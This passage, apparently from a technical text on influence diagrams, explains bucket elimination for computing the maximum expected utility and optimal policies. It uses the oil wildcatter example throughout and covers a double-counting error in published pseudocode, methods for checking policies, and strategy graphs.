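T and S have eight combinations of values, but only four can occur, because S is notest exactly when there is no test. In the script that GeneNetwork hosts, this accounts for twelve zeros among the 24 entries of P(S | O, T). For each of the four impossible combinations, λ and ψ are both 0, so the formula for θ gives 0/0. Each combination has one entry for drilling and one for not drilling, so eight of the sixteen entries of $\theta_O$ are affected.

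Jensen and colleagues define 0/0 as 0, and Madsen and Nilsson (2013) do the same in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*. The convention is safe for two reasons. First, λ is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is 0 only if every term is 0. The terms of ψ are the same numbers multiplied by utilities, so ψ is also 0, and the program never divides a non-zero number by zero. Second, the program later multiplies the quotient by the same λ, which is 0, so the value chosen for 0/0 cannot affect the MEU.

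By the second argument, any finite number would work in place of the zero, which is only a placeholder and does not mean that drilling after an impossible result would break even. If every real payoff is a loss, the placeholder would be the highest value in the table. This causes no errors under a legal ordering, because the program only compares actions in the same state of knowledge, and that state is either possible for all of them or impossible for all of them.

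The program should test whether λ is 0 before dividing. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0/0 gives NaN ("not a number"), and multiplying NaN by zero gives NaN again. Each choice of T has at least one impossible value of S, so without this test the sum over S would be NaN for both choices, and so would the MEU. Marking impossible entries with minus infinity would also fail, because zero times minus infinity is NaN.

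Jensen and colleagues leave x/0 undefined when x is not 0, and a program should stop with an error if this division occurs. The cause may be a negative probability in an input table, or that the program used different probability tables for λ and ψ.

### Values already observed

If the decision maker knows the value of a chance variable before the first decision, the program does not need to average over that variable. It can substitute the known value into every table that contains the variable, including the utility tables.

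When a variable is observed, Dechter's algorithm substitutes its value into each table in its bucket separately and sends each result to the appropriate bucket. Combining the tables first, as in ordinary elimination, would create a needlessly large table. In an example about finding the most probable explanation, the bucket of an observed variable B holds two tables over A and B and one over B and C. If A and C have ten values each, combining these tables would give a table over A and C with 100 entries, while separate substitution leaves three tables of ten entries each.

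Dechter recommends putting observed variables last in the ordering, so that the program substitutes their values first and then works with smaller tables. Substitution is neither a sum nor a maximisation, so it can take place at any time without changing the result. Observed variables can therefore go last even though the rule for legal orderings puts a variable observed before the first decision in the first block.

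Suppose a neighbouring well has struck oil. The probability of this is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 if the wildcatter's own site is dry, wet or soaking, respectively. Substituting this observation leaves a table of these three numbers over O alone, which goes into bucket O. The numbers add up to 1.1, which is fine because they are not a probability distribution over O. Multiplying each p in the earlier table by the number for the matching value of O gives the following results.

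| Situation | λ | θ for drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Test, closed | 0.096 | 115.63 |
| Test, open | 0.118 | 70.34 |
| Test, diffuse | 0.106 | −3.77 |
| No test | 0.32 | 59.38 |

Each λ is now the probability of the test result and the neighbour's strike together. The three values with a test sum to 0.32, the probability of the strike. The division removes this factor from θ, so the utilities are correct given the strike. The test has lost most of its value because a diffuse pattern would now help the wildcatter avoid only a small loss. Avoiding that loss is worth 1.25 on average, far less than the test's price of 10, so the wildcatter should drill without testing, for an expected utility of 59.38.

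The MEU given the evidence is 59.38, the utility component alone. The final probability component still contains the factor of 0.32, so multiplying the two components would give 0.32 × 59.38 = 19. The best action would be the same, because no decision can influence something already observed, so the factor is equal for every action. If the factor is 0, the evidence is impossible under the model. The convention for 0/0 would then make the program report an MEU of 0, so it should check the factor first.

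A value that the decision maker will learn only later does not count as evidence. Madsen and Jensen state the general restriction that the program cannot fix a variable's value when computing the MEU of a decision that comes before the observation. The wildcatter therefore cannot substitute "closed" for S while deciding whether to test. Once the test has shown a closed pattern, the wildcatter can run the program again with T and S both fixed. Drilling is then worth 87.5 and not drilling 0, before subtracting the 10 already spent from each.

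### Probability–utility pairs

Other exact methods for influence diagrams also pair a probability table with a utility table throughout the calculation. In the junction-tree method of Jensen and colleagues, each cluster of variables has a probability table φ and a utility table ψ. At the start, φ is the product of the probability tables assigned to the cluster, and ψ is the sum of the utility tables assigned to it.

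A cluster passes information to its neighbour by eliminating the variables that the two do not share. For chance variables, the message consists of the sum of φ, which is λ in bucket elimination, and the sum of φ × ψ, which is the undivided ψ. The neighbour multiplies its probability table by λ, divides the second sum by λ to get θ, and adds θ to its utility table. The message therefore contains the same information as the pair (λ, θ), since multiplying θ by λ gives back the second sum. The exception is where λ is 0, but the utility is irrelevant there.

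In its basic form, bucket elimination divides after each chance variable whose bucket contains a utility, whereas the junction-tree method divides only when a message passes between clusters. One message can eliminate several variables. The main example of Jensen and colleagues has nine clusters and eight messages. They considered dividing less often an advantage over Shenoy's earlier method, which, like bucket elimination, divides after individual eliminations.

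Their method solves the wildcatter's problem without division. Eliminating O links T, S and D to one another, so all four variables form a single cluster and there are no messages. The program adds U₁ and U₂ at the start and works with the total payoff of each outcome. For a closed pattern followed by drilling, it computes 0.05 × (−80) + 0.09 × 40 + 0.10 × 190 = 18.6, the same contribution as before. The drawback is a larger utility table. U₁ has two entries and U₂ has six, but their sum has twelve because it depends on T, O and D.

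Madsen and Nilsson define pairs, each with a probability part and a utility part, that match bucket elimination exactly. To combine two pairs, they multiply the probability parts and add the utility parts. To sum out a variable, they apply the formulas for λ and θ, including the division. The product of a pair's two parts behaves like an ordinary table. In bucket O, for example, 0.24 × 87.5 gives the undivided sum of 21.

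Keeping the parts separate in pairs also lets a program combine the tables in any grouping without changing the result, and it multiplies by the probability only once. If it multiplied θ by λ before adding U₁, it would get 0.24 × 87.5 − 10 = 11 for a closed pattern, instead of 0.24 × (87.5 − 10) = 18.6.

Shachter's arc-reversal method requires more division. To reverse the arc from O to S, the program replaces P(O) and P(S | O, T) with P(S | T) and P(O | S, T), and must divide to obtain P(O | S, T). *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making* (Shachter and Ndilikilikesha, 2013; first presented in 1993) describes a version that avoids the division. Its tables don't have to be conditional probabilities, as long as they are non-negative and their product gives the correct joint distribution. For the same reversal, the program stores the 24 products P(O)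 P(S | O, T) at node O and the single number 1 at node S, whereas the ordinary version would store 24 numbers at O and eight at S. This reduces the work by only a constant factor.

### Skipping unnecessary divisions

Bucket elimination can also skip many of its divisions. When the only probability table in the bucket is the variable's own, λ is 1 everywhere, because the table's entries add up to 1 for each combination of the parents' values. Dividing by λ then changes nothing, and Madsen and Jensen do not compute it. The program can also keep the undivided sum if no other utility table remains, because there is nothing to add θ to.

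Dechter suggested a simpler test in a longer version of the bucket elimination paper, published in 1998. Dechter divides only if the bucket contains an observation or a λ from an earlier elimination, on the grounds that λ is otherwise constant. This holds if every chance variable comes after its parents in the ordering, because each bucket then starts with only one probability table. But in the wildcatter's ordering, S has to come before its parent O, and $\lambda_O$ varies between 0 and 1 even though bucket O contains no observation or earlier λ.

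A program that followed this test and left out $\lambda_O$ would still return 22.5 for the wildcatter, but only because no utility table contains S. If a data company paid the wildcatter 10 whenever a test showed a closed pattern, the value of testing would rise by 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 and the MEU would rise to 24.9. Without $\lambda_O$, the program would count the full 10 and return 32.5. Checking whether λ is 1 everywhere is safer.

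Madsen and Jensen postpone each division for as long as possible, in case it cancels out. In their small example with two chance variables and one decision, dividing immediately takes 25 arithmetic operations, while postponing takes 21 because all four divisions turn out to be unnecessary. Division is also unnecessary for the wildcatter's drilling decision. After a closed pattern, comparing 21 with 0 leads to the same choice as comparing 87.5 with 0, since both actions have the same λ.

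Madsen and Jensen also solved the four-decision example of Jensen and colleagues without any divisions. With two-valued variables, their method needed 161 operations, while the original junction-tree method needed 575, not counting those used to set up its initial tables. Much of this difference comes from keeping tables separate and skipping sums that equal 1, so it does not measure the effect of division alone. Madsen and Jensen believed that most divisions are rarely necessary, but acknowledged that this needed empirical tests or a deeper analysis.

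When a division is unavoidable, they recommend dividing the product p before summing out the variable, on the grounds that the table for ψ is at least as large as the table for p. But in bucket O the table for ψ is smaller. It has 16 entries and p has 24, because summing out O divides the number of entries by three and including D only doubles it. Summing first and dividing afterwards therefore takes less computation in this bucket.

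## Top-down pass: maximising over decisions

After eliminating O, the program processes bucket D, where it chooses whether to drill for each combination of T and S. Eliminating a decision takes less arithmetic than eliminating a chance variable because it needs no averaging or division. However, maximising in this way is correct only because the probabilities in the bucket are the same for every action.

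### The update for a decision

As before, p is the product of the bucket's probability components, u is the sum of its utility components, and P′ and U′ cover the other buckets. The program has to compute

$$\max_D P'\,p\,(U'+u)$$

P′ does not contain D and is never negative, so it can move outside the maximisation. (A negative factor could not, because multiplying by −2, say, turns the best action into the worst.) If p does not vary with D, it can move outside for the same reason. U′ adds the same amount to every action, so it does not affect which one is best. The result is

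$$P'\,p\,\big(U'+\max_D u\big)$$

This already has the form that the next elimination needs. The program therefore passes on the probability components with their values unchanged and D removed from their scopes, together with one new utility component:

$$\theta_D=\max_D u$$

It does not multiply $\theta_D$ by p, because p is already among the components it passes on.

Wilson and Marinescu (2020), in *An axiomatic framework for influence diagram computation with partially ordered preferences*, prove that this rule is correct. Their algorithm removes D from a probability component by substituting any one action, since all actions give the same numbers. It does this for each component separately, without multiplying them together, which keeps the tables small.

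The program has to add the utility components before it maximises. Suppose one table gives 20 for drilling and another gives −30, while not drilling is worth 0 in both. Drilling is worth −10 in total, so the best choice is not to drill, which is worth 0. Maximising each table separately would give 20 + 0 = 20, which wrongly combines the income from drilling with the zero cost of not drilling.

Chance variables do not have this restriction, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Wilson and Marinescu therefore average each utility table in a chance bucket separately. They point out that combining the tables first, as Jensen and colleagues do, can create very large ones.

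### Why the probabilities do not vary with the decision

Intuitively, the remaining probability components describe what the decision maker has observed so far, and a choice cannot change the probability of something that has already happened. Jensen and colleagues state the result as a lemma without proof. Wilson and Marinescu, who allow more general kinds of probability and utility, call it "not at all trivial to prove" and prove it in an appendix. A short argument is enough to prove it for ordinary probability tables.

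Suppose the program has eliminated everything that comes after D in a legal ordering, and take any remaining probability component λ. The program built λ by multiplying some of the diagram's original probability tables and summing out some chance variables. If it has already eliminated later decisions, we can fix each of them at any action. The choice doesn't matter because the argument below applies to those decisions first.

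1. Suppose the group contains the table of a chance variable Z that D can influence, meaning that a directed path leads from D to Z. The decision maker cannot have observed Z before choosing D, because the arc from Z into D or an earlier decision would then complete a directed cycle. Z therefore comes after D in the ordering, and the program has already summed it out.
2. When the program summed out Z, it combined every table that contained Z, so all of those tables are in the group. They are Z's own table and the tables of its chance children. D can influence the children too, so the program has also summed them out.
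3. With the decisions fixed, the sums can be done in any order. Start with an influenced variable that has no chance children in the group. Only its own table contains it, and the entries of that table add up to 1 for each combination of the parents' values. Summing out the variable therefore replaces the table with 1. Repeat this until no influenced variables remain.
4. Every table left in the group belongs to a variable that D cannot influence. None of these variables has D as a parent, so none of the tables contains D. The remaining sums cannot introduce it, so λ does not vary with D.

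This holds for each component, so it also holds for their product p. The components can still vary with earlier observations. In the wildcatter problem, $\lambda_O(T,S)$ is 0.24, 0.35 or 0.41 after a test, depending on the pattern.

The argument also holds only if every variable that D can influence has been eliminated. Suppose the wildcatter sees the result of one survey, chooses a second test, sees its result and then decides whether to drill. The joint probability of the two results varies with the choice of second test. Once the program sums out the second result, only the probability of the first remains, which is the same for every choice. But the table still has a separate entry for each choice of second test, because the program tracks scopes and does not check whether the entries are equal.

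The lemma provides a check that takes little computation. Before removing a decision from a probability component, the program can compare the component's entries for the different actions. If they differ by more than rounding error, the ordering or the tables are wrong. For example, in the illegal ordering S, T, D, O, bucket T contains $\lambda_O(T,S)$, whose entry for a closed pattern is 0.24 with a test and 0 without one.

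The check can also catch typing errors. If someone enters 0.5 instead of 0.6 for the probability of a diffuse pattern over dry ground, the probabilities in that row add up to 0.9. When the program reaches bucket T, the probability component is then 0.95 for testing and 1 for not testing.

This check does not catch every error. The illegal orderings T, D, S, O and T, S, O, D both pass, because they never put a probability component in bucket D and the one in bucket T is 1 for both choices. If P(dry) were mistakenly entered as 0.4 instead of 0.5, the component in bucket T would be 0.9 for both choices, so the mistake would also pass. It would show up only at the end, when the final probability component should be 1, or the probability of the evidence if there is any.

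### From bucket D to the MEU

Bucket $D$ contains only $\theta_O(T,S,D)$, so the program has no probabilities to pass on and only keeps the larger value over $D$ for each combination of $T$ and $S$.

| Situation | Drill | Do not drill | $\theta_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, closed | 87.5 | 0 | 87.5 |
| Test, open | 32.86 | 0 | 32.86 |
| Test, diffuse | −30.49 | 0 | 0 |
| No test | 20 | 0 | 20 |

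The new table $\theta_D(T,S)$ goes into bucket S. S is a chance variable, so the program uses the update from the previous section. The new probability component $\lambda_S(T)$ is 1 for both choices of T. The new utility component is

$$\theta_S(\text{yes})=0.24\times87.5+0.35\times32.86+0.41\times0=32.5,\qquad \theta_S(\text{no})=1\times20=20$$

The impossible combinations, such as a closed pattern without a test, have a probability of 0 and contribute nothing.

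The value of using the test result to decide whether to drill is 32.5, before subtracting the test's cost. It has to be at least 20, since the wildcatter could ignore the result and always drill, and at most 55, the value with perfect information.

Bucket T now contains $U_1(T)$, $\lambda_S(T)$ and $\theta_S(T)$. T is a decision, so the program adds the utilities and takes the maximum:

- testing is worth −10 + 32.5 = 22.5;
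- not testing is worth 0 + 20 = 20.

The new utility component is the number 22.5. Removing T from $\lambda_S$ leaves 1. The MEU is their product, 22.5, which agrees with the list of ten plans at the start.

| Bucket | Components when processed | New probability component | New utility component |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | P(O), P(S \| O, T), U₂(O, D) | $\lambda_O(T,S)$ | $\theta_O(T,S,D)$ |
| D | $\theta_O(T,S,D)$ | None | $\theta_D(T,S)$ |
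| S | $\lambda_O(T,S)$, $\theta_D(T,S)$ | $\lambda_S(T)$ | $\theta_S(T)$ |
| T | U₁(T), $\lambda_S(T)$, $\theta_S(T)$ | 1 | 22.5 |

Wilson and Marinescu work through the same four buckets with a more accurate test, which accounts for the MEU of 42.75 in some papers. In their test, a closed pattern appears with probability 0.95 over soaking ground, 0.03 over wet ground and 0.01 over dry ground. Drilling after a closed pattern is worth 186.8 on average, compared with 87.5 here. Before its cost is subtracted, their test raises the value of the site from 20 to 52.75, close to the 55 that perfect information would give.

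### A double-counting error in published pseudocode

Two earlier papers print a different rule for decisions. One is Marinescu and Wilson's paper on order-of-magnitude influence diagrams, whose algorithm is called ELIM-OOM-ID. The other is the paper on several objectives by Marinescu and colleagues, whose algorithm is called ELIM-MOID. In both, the program passes on two components from a decision bucket:

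$$\lambda_D=\max_D p,\qquad \theta_D=\max_D\,(p\,u)$$

The first is harmless, because p does not vary with D and taking its maximum only removes D from the scope. The second is wrong whenever p differs from 1, because the utility has already been multiplied by p and the program will multiply it by p again when it combines the two components in a later bucket. Both papers correctly state that p is constant with respect to the decision, but p can still depend on the observation, for example 0.24 after one and 0.35 after another.

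A small example shows the effect. Oil lies under either the northern or the southern half of a field, with equal probability. The problem has four variables:

- X, the half with the oil, which the driller never observes directly;
- S, a map that shows the correct half and is seen before drilling;
- D, the half in which to drill;
- Y, the outcome, which is a strike if D matches X and a dry hole otherwise.

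A strike is worth 10 and a dry hole 0. The driller follows the map and always strikes oil, so the MEU is 10.

A legal ordering is S, D, X, Y. The program eliminates Y first, using P(Y | X, D) and the payoff U(Y). For each combination of X and D, the probabilities of Y's two outcomes add up to 1, so $\lambda_Y(X,D)$ is a table of ones. This table goes into bucket X because X comes after D in the ordering.

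Bucket X now contains P(X), P(S | X), $\lambda_Y(X,D)$ and the utility table $\theta_Y(X,D)$. Summing out X gives

$$\lambda_X(S,D)=\sum_X P(X)\,P(S\mid X)\times1=P(S)=0.5$$

The component's values depend only on S, but the table of ones has added D to its scope, so it goes into bucket D instead of bucket S. The utility component $\theta_X(S,D)$, which is 10 if the driller follows the map and 0 otherwise, also goes into bucket D.

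| | Correct rule | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability passed on for each map reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility passed on for each map reading | 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Result in bucket S | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5 |

The printed rule gives each map reading a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the weights add up to a half. In general, it weights the value after each signal by the square of the signal's probability. With ten equally likely signals, it would return a tenth of the correct value.

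The driller would still follow the map, because multiplying both actions by 0.5 does not change which is better. The error affects earlier decisions. Suppose the driller can first sell the drilling rights for a guaranteed 7. Keeping them is worth 10, but a program using the printed rule would compare 5 with 7 and recommend selling. If the payoffs were losses, the error would make an option look better than it is. A guaranteed loss of 10 would count as a loss of 5, and the program might choose it over a guaranteed loss of 7.

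ELIM-OOM-ID was designed for order-of-magnitude estimates, which can hide the error of multiplying by a probability twice. With a scale based on powers of ten, it treats a probability of 0.5 as 1, so the second multiplication changes nothing. But if a signal had a probability of 0.01, the second multiplication would reduce the payoff after that signal by two further orders of magnitude.

The program used for a paper's experiments may not have had the same error as the printed pseudocode. The printed error is also not evidence of a mistake in Dechter's algorithm, although both papers build on Dechter's framework.

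### Why the wildcatter example does not reveal the error

The printed rule correctly solves the wildcatter example, which both papers use. Drilling (D) does not influence any chance variable in the diagram, so bucket D contains no probability components. ELIM-OOM-ID has a separate line for this case, which maximises the summed utilities, while in ELIM-MOID the product of no tables is 1. Bucket T contains a probability component, $\lambda_S(T)$, but its entries are all 1 because the wildcatter observes nothing before choosing T.

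The error can therefore occur only when a decision follows an uncertain observation and also influences a later chance variable. Many real problems meet both conditions. For example, a doctor chooses a treatment after seeing a test result, and the treatment affects the patient's response.

The wildcatter's problem gains both features if we replace the payoff table U₂(O, D) with a chance variable R for the proceeds, which takes the values −70, 0, 50 and 200 and is fully determined by O and D. The utility is then the value of R. This does not change the underlying problem, so the MEU is still 22.5.

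In this version, summing out R leaves a table of ones over O and D. Summing out O then puts P(S | T) into bucket D with D in its scope. The printed rule multiplies the value of drilling after a closed pattern by its probability, 0.24, which turns 87.5 back into 21. For an open pattern, 32.86 becomes 11.5. In bucket S, the program multiplies by the same probabilities again:

0.24 × 21 + 0.35 × 11.5 + 0.41 × 0 = 9.07.

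After subtracting the cost of 10, testing appears to be worth about −0.94. Not testing is still worth 20, because notest has a probability of 1. The program therefore recommends drilling without a test and reports an MEU of 20. These are the same wrong figures as in the previous section, where the program left out the division in bucket O. Here it divides correctly, but the extra multiplication in bucket D undoes the division.

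### Two repairs

The first repair is to divide by the product before passing on the utility:

$$\theta_D=\frac{\max_D\,(p\,u)}{\max_D p}$$

Since p does not vary with D, this equals $\max_D u$. In the map example, the division turns 5 back into 10. If p is 0, the program takes 0/0 to be 0, as it does for chance variables. Jensen and colleagues divide this way in their junction-tree method, where the multiplication is useful because the program divides only once per message. In bucket elimination, multiplying by p and then dividing by it is wasted work.

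The second repair is to remove the decision from any probability table that does not depend on it, and to maximise the utilities without multiplying. Wilson and Marinescu give this rule in their 2020 article. By the lemma, every probability component in a decision's bucket can be treated this way, so the program does not have to test the numbers first.

A program could also remove D from a table's scope as soon as the table stops depending on it. In the map example, P(S) would then go straight into bucket S, bucket D would contain only utilities, and even the printed rule would return 10. But the program would have to recognise such tables when it creates them. Discarding tables of ones would work for the map and for the redrawn wildcatter diagram, where a table of ones brings D into the scope, but it would fail for the wildcatter who chooses a second test after seeing the first result. There,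 the table left after summing out the second result contains the probabilities of the first result, which are not 1, and its scope still lists the choice of second test even though the table doesn't depend on it.

These small problems make good test cases for a new implementation. It should return 10 for the map, recommend keeping the drilling rights rather than selling them for 7, and return 22.5 for both versions of the wildcatter's diagram.

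## Bottom-up pass: reading off and checking the decision rules

The top-down pass has computed the MEU of 22.5, but not the policy that achieves it. The bottom-up pass finds that policy by returning to the decision buckets, from the first to the last. In each one, the program adds up the utility components and records the best action for every combination of the other variables:

$$\delta_D=\arg\max_D u$$

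As before, u is the sum of the utility components in the bucket. Arg max returns the action with the largest value, whereas max returns the value. The resulting table, $\delta_D$, is the decision rule for D. The program can skip the chance buckets because the decision maker doesn't choose the values of their variables.

For the wildcatter, the program compares testing with not testing in bucket T, then drilling with not drilling in bucket D.

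| What the wildcatter knows | Best action | Advantage over the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Test | 2.5 |
| Test, closed | Drill | 87.5 |
| Test, open | Drill | 32.86 |
| Test, diffuse | Do not drill | 30.49 |
| No test | Drill | 20 |

The wildcatter should therefore test, then drill if the pattern is closed or open but not if it is diffuse. The last row applies only if the wildcatter skips the test, which never happens under this policy.

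The two papers with the double-counting error also multiply u by the bucket's probabilities in this pass. Here the extra factor is harmless because it is the same for every action.

If the program fills in every entry of every rule, it can visit the decision buckets in any order. If it needs only the entries that the policy can reach, visiting the buckets from first to last saves work. For example, if the policy is to test, the program needs three comparisons in bucket D instead of eight.

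### Storing the actions or recomputing them

The program already found the best actions when it computed $\theta_D$ in the top-down pass, so it could have stored them then. Dechter's algorithm for the most probable explanation does this, and its second pass only looks up the recorded values. The pseudocode of Hansen and colleagues also records each rule as it eliminates the decision. Marinescu and Wilson instead keep the buckets and recompute the actions in the second pass.

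Storing the actions usually takes less memory. The wildcatter's rule for D has eight entries of one bit each, while $\theta_O(T,S,D)$ has sixteen numbers, or 1,024 bits at the usual precision. But a bucket can be much smaller than its rule if it contains many small tables. Suppose twenty utility tables each link a two-valued decision to a different two-valued observation. The tables have 80 entries in total, while the rule has more than a million. The top-down pass still has to compute the million maximum values, but the program can discard them after use.

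Recomputing a whole rule repeats all the additions and comparisons of the first pass. Recomputing one entry takes little computation, so a program that keeps the buckets can work out the action for a situation only when it arises. The buckets can also be used to find how much better the best action is than the others, which can't be determined from a list of actions alone.

With a single decision, it may be enough to store the diagram. The decision maker can then enter the observed values as evidence and compute the expected utility of each action, as Jensen points out in *Approximate representation of optimal strategies from influence diagrams*. This is harder with several decisions, because choosing an early action requires a forecast of the later ones. In Jensen's example, the decision maker knows eleven variables with five values each at the last of three decisions, so the rule for that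 decision has about 49 million entries. Jensen suggests summarising the past in a chain of artificial "history variables". The largest table then has 1.5 million entries in one version of the scheme and 187,000 in another, but the resulting rule is approximate.

### Rules that ignore some of what is known

A decision rule needs only the variables that share a utility component with the decision when the program reaches the decision's bucket. These can be far fewer than the variables the decision maker knows.

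Hansen and colleagues give an example with two stages. The decision maker observes a state Y₁, chooses D₁, observes a new state Y₂ and chooses D₂. Each payoff depends only on the state and action of its own stage. With two-valued variables, there are eight possible histories before D₂, but the bucket for D₂ contains only the second payoff table, so the rule has two entries, one for each value of Y₂. Once the decision maker has seen Y₂, the earlier state and action do not affect the choice.

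The program extends such a rule to everything the decision maker knows by copying the action for each value of Y₂ to all four combinations of Y₁ and D₁. The extended rule is still optimal because the missing variables do not affect the comparison. Copying also works for observations that the program removed as irrelevant before solving.

The program should take the decision rule's scope from the utility components alone. Marinescu and Wilson use every table in the bucket, including the probability components, which can add variables that have no effect on the choice.

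A rule can also include a variable it does not need. For example, the wildcatter's rule for D includes T, although S alone is enough. A program can detect such variables after solving if it ignores the impossible combinations.

### Ties and situations that never arise

If the seismic test cost 12.5 instead of 10, testing and not testing would both be worth 20, so either choice would be optimal. The program passes on only the maximum value, so it can break each tie separately without lowering the expected utility. Marinescu and colleagues break ties at random, but a fixed order of preference makes the output reproducible. Since rounding can turn an exact tie into a tiny difference, it is safer to treat nearly equal values as tied and report both actions.

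Some ties result from imprecise numbers. Marinescu and Wilson solve the wildcatter's problem using only orders of magnitude and keep all the tied actions. With a scale based on powers of ten, testing ties with not testing, although their exact values in that version of the problem are 42.75 and 20. With powers of a thousand, the two available actions tie in each of the policy's seven entries, so all 2⁷ = 128 policies count as optimal.

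The wildcatter's rule for D has eight entries, of which the policy can reach three. A fourth, for drilling without a test, covers a possible situation that the policy avoids. It is worth keeping because if the seismic crew fails to turn up, the wildcatter should still drill, for an expected value of 20.

The other four entries are for impossible situations, where both actions have the placeholder value 0, so the program's recommendation depends only on how it breaks ties. It should mark these entries as impossible instead of printing an action. Bucket D contains no probabilities, so the program has to identify the impossible entries from the zeros in $\lambda_O(T,S)$, which is in bucket S.

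In large diagrams, most entries in a decision rule can be useless in practice. Luque, Arias and Díez (2017), in *Synthesis of Strategies in Influence Diagrams*, describe a diagram for deciding which tests to give patients with lung cancer. Its largest rule had more than 15,000 entries, but their method reduced the policy to a tree with five leaves. They argue that huge tables make it hard to find mistakes in a model and to convince experts that its recommendations are reasonable.

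### Evaluating the policy

The MEU and the policy provide a check on each other. If both are correct, following the policy must give an expected utility equal to the MEU. The check has four steps:

1. Confirm that each rule uses only variables that the decision maker knows at that point.
2. Write each rule as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 for the action it prescribes in each situation and a 0 for every other action.
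3. Multiply these tables by the original probability tables and the total utility, then sum over all the variables, including the decisions.
4. Compare the result with the MEU.

In symbols, the third step is

$$EU_\Delta=\sum_{\mathbf X,\mathbf D}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i\Big)\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{m}\delta_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{r}U_j\Big)$$

where **D** is the set of decisions and each $\delta_k$ is now a table of zeros and ones. This table works like the conditional probability table of a chance variable, so the diagram has become a Bayesian network with payoffs. There are no maximisations left, and the program can sum over the variables in any order. It needs neither a legal ordering nor any division, which makes the check largely independent of the steps most likely to go wrong.

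The zeros eliminate all but nine of the wildcatter's 48 combinations of values. These nine pair each seismic pattern with each oil content after a test. Their contributions sum to 21 + 11.5 − 10 = 22.5, which matches the MEU.

As in the top-down pass, the program should also check the probabilities alone. Without the utilities, the sum must equal 1 if there is no evidence.

If the diagram is too large for an exact sum, a program can simulate the policy many times and average the payoffs. For the wildcatter, 10,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.9, which is easily small enough to rule out an MEU of 55. A million runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.09 and separate 22.5 from 20 much more clearly.

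A match proves only that the policy achieves the reported MEU. That MEU cannot be too high, since no policy can exceed the true maximum, but a better policy may still exist.

### Enumerating every policy

On a small diagram, the program can check the result by evaluating every policy and taking the highest value. The wildcatter problem has 512 policies, which amount to ten distinct plans. Marinescu and colleagues give independent figures for four policies in a version of the problem that also counts environmental damage. The expected payoffs they list are 22.5, 20, 11 and 0, which all agree with the values for the ten plans.

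The next table applies both checks to errors from the previous sections, together with a typing error in the payoffs.

| Error | Reported MEU | Value of the returned policy | Best value by enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting in the map example | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, with the option to sell for 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| No division in bucket O | 20 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Illegal ordering T, D, S, O | 20 | 20 | 22.5 |
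| Illegal ordering T, S, O, D | 55 | 55 | 22.5 |
| Payoff of −70 entered as −7 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

Evaluating the policy reveals the first error, because following the map is worth 10 and the program reported 5. It does not reveal the second, because the program wrongly recommends selling the drilling rights but correctly values that plan at 7. In the next two rows, the program recommends drilling without a test and correctly values that plan at 20, so only enumeration shows that a better plan exists.

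The ordering T, S, O, D produces a drilling rule that depends on the oil content. The sum can still be computed with this rule and equals 55, so the program has to check the scope of each rule before computing the sum. Neither check detects the mistyped payoff, because both use the same wrong table. They would also miss an arc left out of the diagram. To find such mistakes, someone has to compare the diagram and its tables with the original problem.

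Both checks can miss an error in an entry that the policy never reaches. If the rule's entry for no test were wrongly "don't drill", the policy would still be worth 22.5. To test that entry, the program can fix T at no and evaluate the rule again. The result should be 20, the value for not testing that was computed in bucket T.

When there are too many policies to enumerate, the program can instead change one entry of the policy at a time and check whether the expected utility rises. In each test, it chooses actions for all earlier decisions uniformly at random, so that every possible situation can arise, and later decisions follow their rules. If no change helps, the last rule is optimal in every possible situation, the rule before it is optimal given the last one, and so on back to the first. The wildcatter's policy has nine entries with two actions each, so the program tests nine changes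 instead of 512 policies.

The random choices are essential. For example, the ordering T, D, S, O produces the policy of skipping the test and always drilling. Changing only the choice of test lowers the policy's value from 20 to 10. Changing only the action after a diffuse pattern has no effect, because that pattern never arises without the test. But if the program chooses T at random, always drilling is worth 15, and not drilling after a diffuse pattern raises this to 21.25, which exposes the error.

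### Strategy graphs

A table repeats the same action many times and includes situations that never occur. Hansen and colleagues propose storing the policy as a strategy graph instead. The graph has a decision node for each action and an observation node for each value to look up. A decision node has one outgoing arc, labelled with the chosen action, while the arcs from an observation node correspond to the possible values. To apply the policy, the decision maker starts at the top and follows the matching arcs.

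The program builds the graph during the top-down pass. Alongside each utility table, it keeps a second table that links every entry to a node. In the wildcatter problem, eliminating O creates no nodes because the wildcatter never observes O. Eliminating D creates eight decision nodes, one for each combination of T and S. Eliminating S adds two observation nodes, and eliminating T adds one decision node, for a total of eleven.

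The program then drops impossible values, skips observations that make no difference, and removes nodes that the policy cannot reach. It also merges nodes with the same labels and the same successors. Four of the wildcatter's nodes remain: test, look at the pattern, drill, and don't drill. The wildcatter drills if the pattern is closed or open, but not if it is diffuse. When two actions tie, Hansen and colleagues choose one that allows a merge. Shi and Hansen, in *Strategy Representation and Compression for Influence Diagrams*, also merge observation nodes that differ only in what follows an impossible value.

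For the mildew problem, these steps reduce the graph from 21 nodes to six. The 16 entries of the farmer's rule then fit into a short description. The farmer need not spray if they observe little or no mildew, or if the crop looks very good. Otherwise, the farmer should spray heavily if the mildew is severe and the crop is in only fair condition, and moderately in all other cases.

Arthronet, a medical influence diagram, is a more demanding test. It covers four decisions about a knee replacement, including whether to implant the prosthesis and whether to remove it later. It has ten observed variables and one hidden variable, infection.

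| Stage of simplification | Nodes | Arcs |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 149,695 | 232,638 |
| After removing actions the policy does not choose | 10,344 | 15,526 |
| After removing impossible observations | 1,141 | 1,408 |
| After removing observations that make no difference | 892 | 1,159 |
| After merging duplicates | 60 | 105 |

The order of elimination within each block affects the size of the graph but not the MEU. Hansen and colleagues tried every legal ordering for Arthronet; the smallest graph had 60 nodes, and the average was slightly over 80. They also halved the graph's size by accepting small losses at individual steps, which lowered the expected utility from 0.496 to 0.468.

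These graphs are much smaller than the tables, but the experiments measured their size, not how well people understood them. A simplified graph also omits advice for anyone who departs from the policy. The wildcatter's four-node graph, for example, no longer includes the instruction to drill if there was no test.

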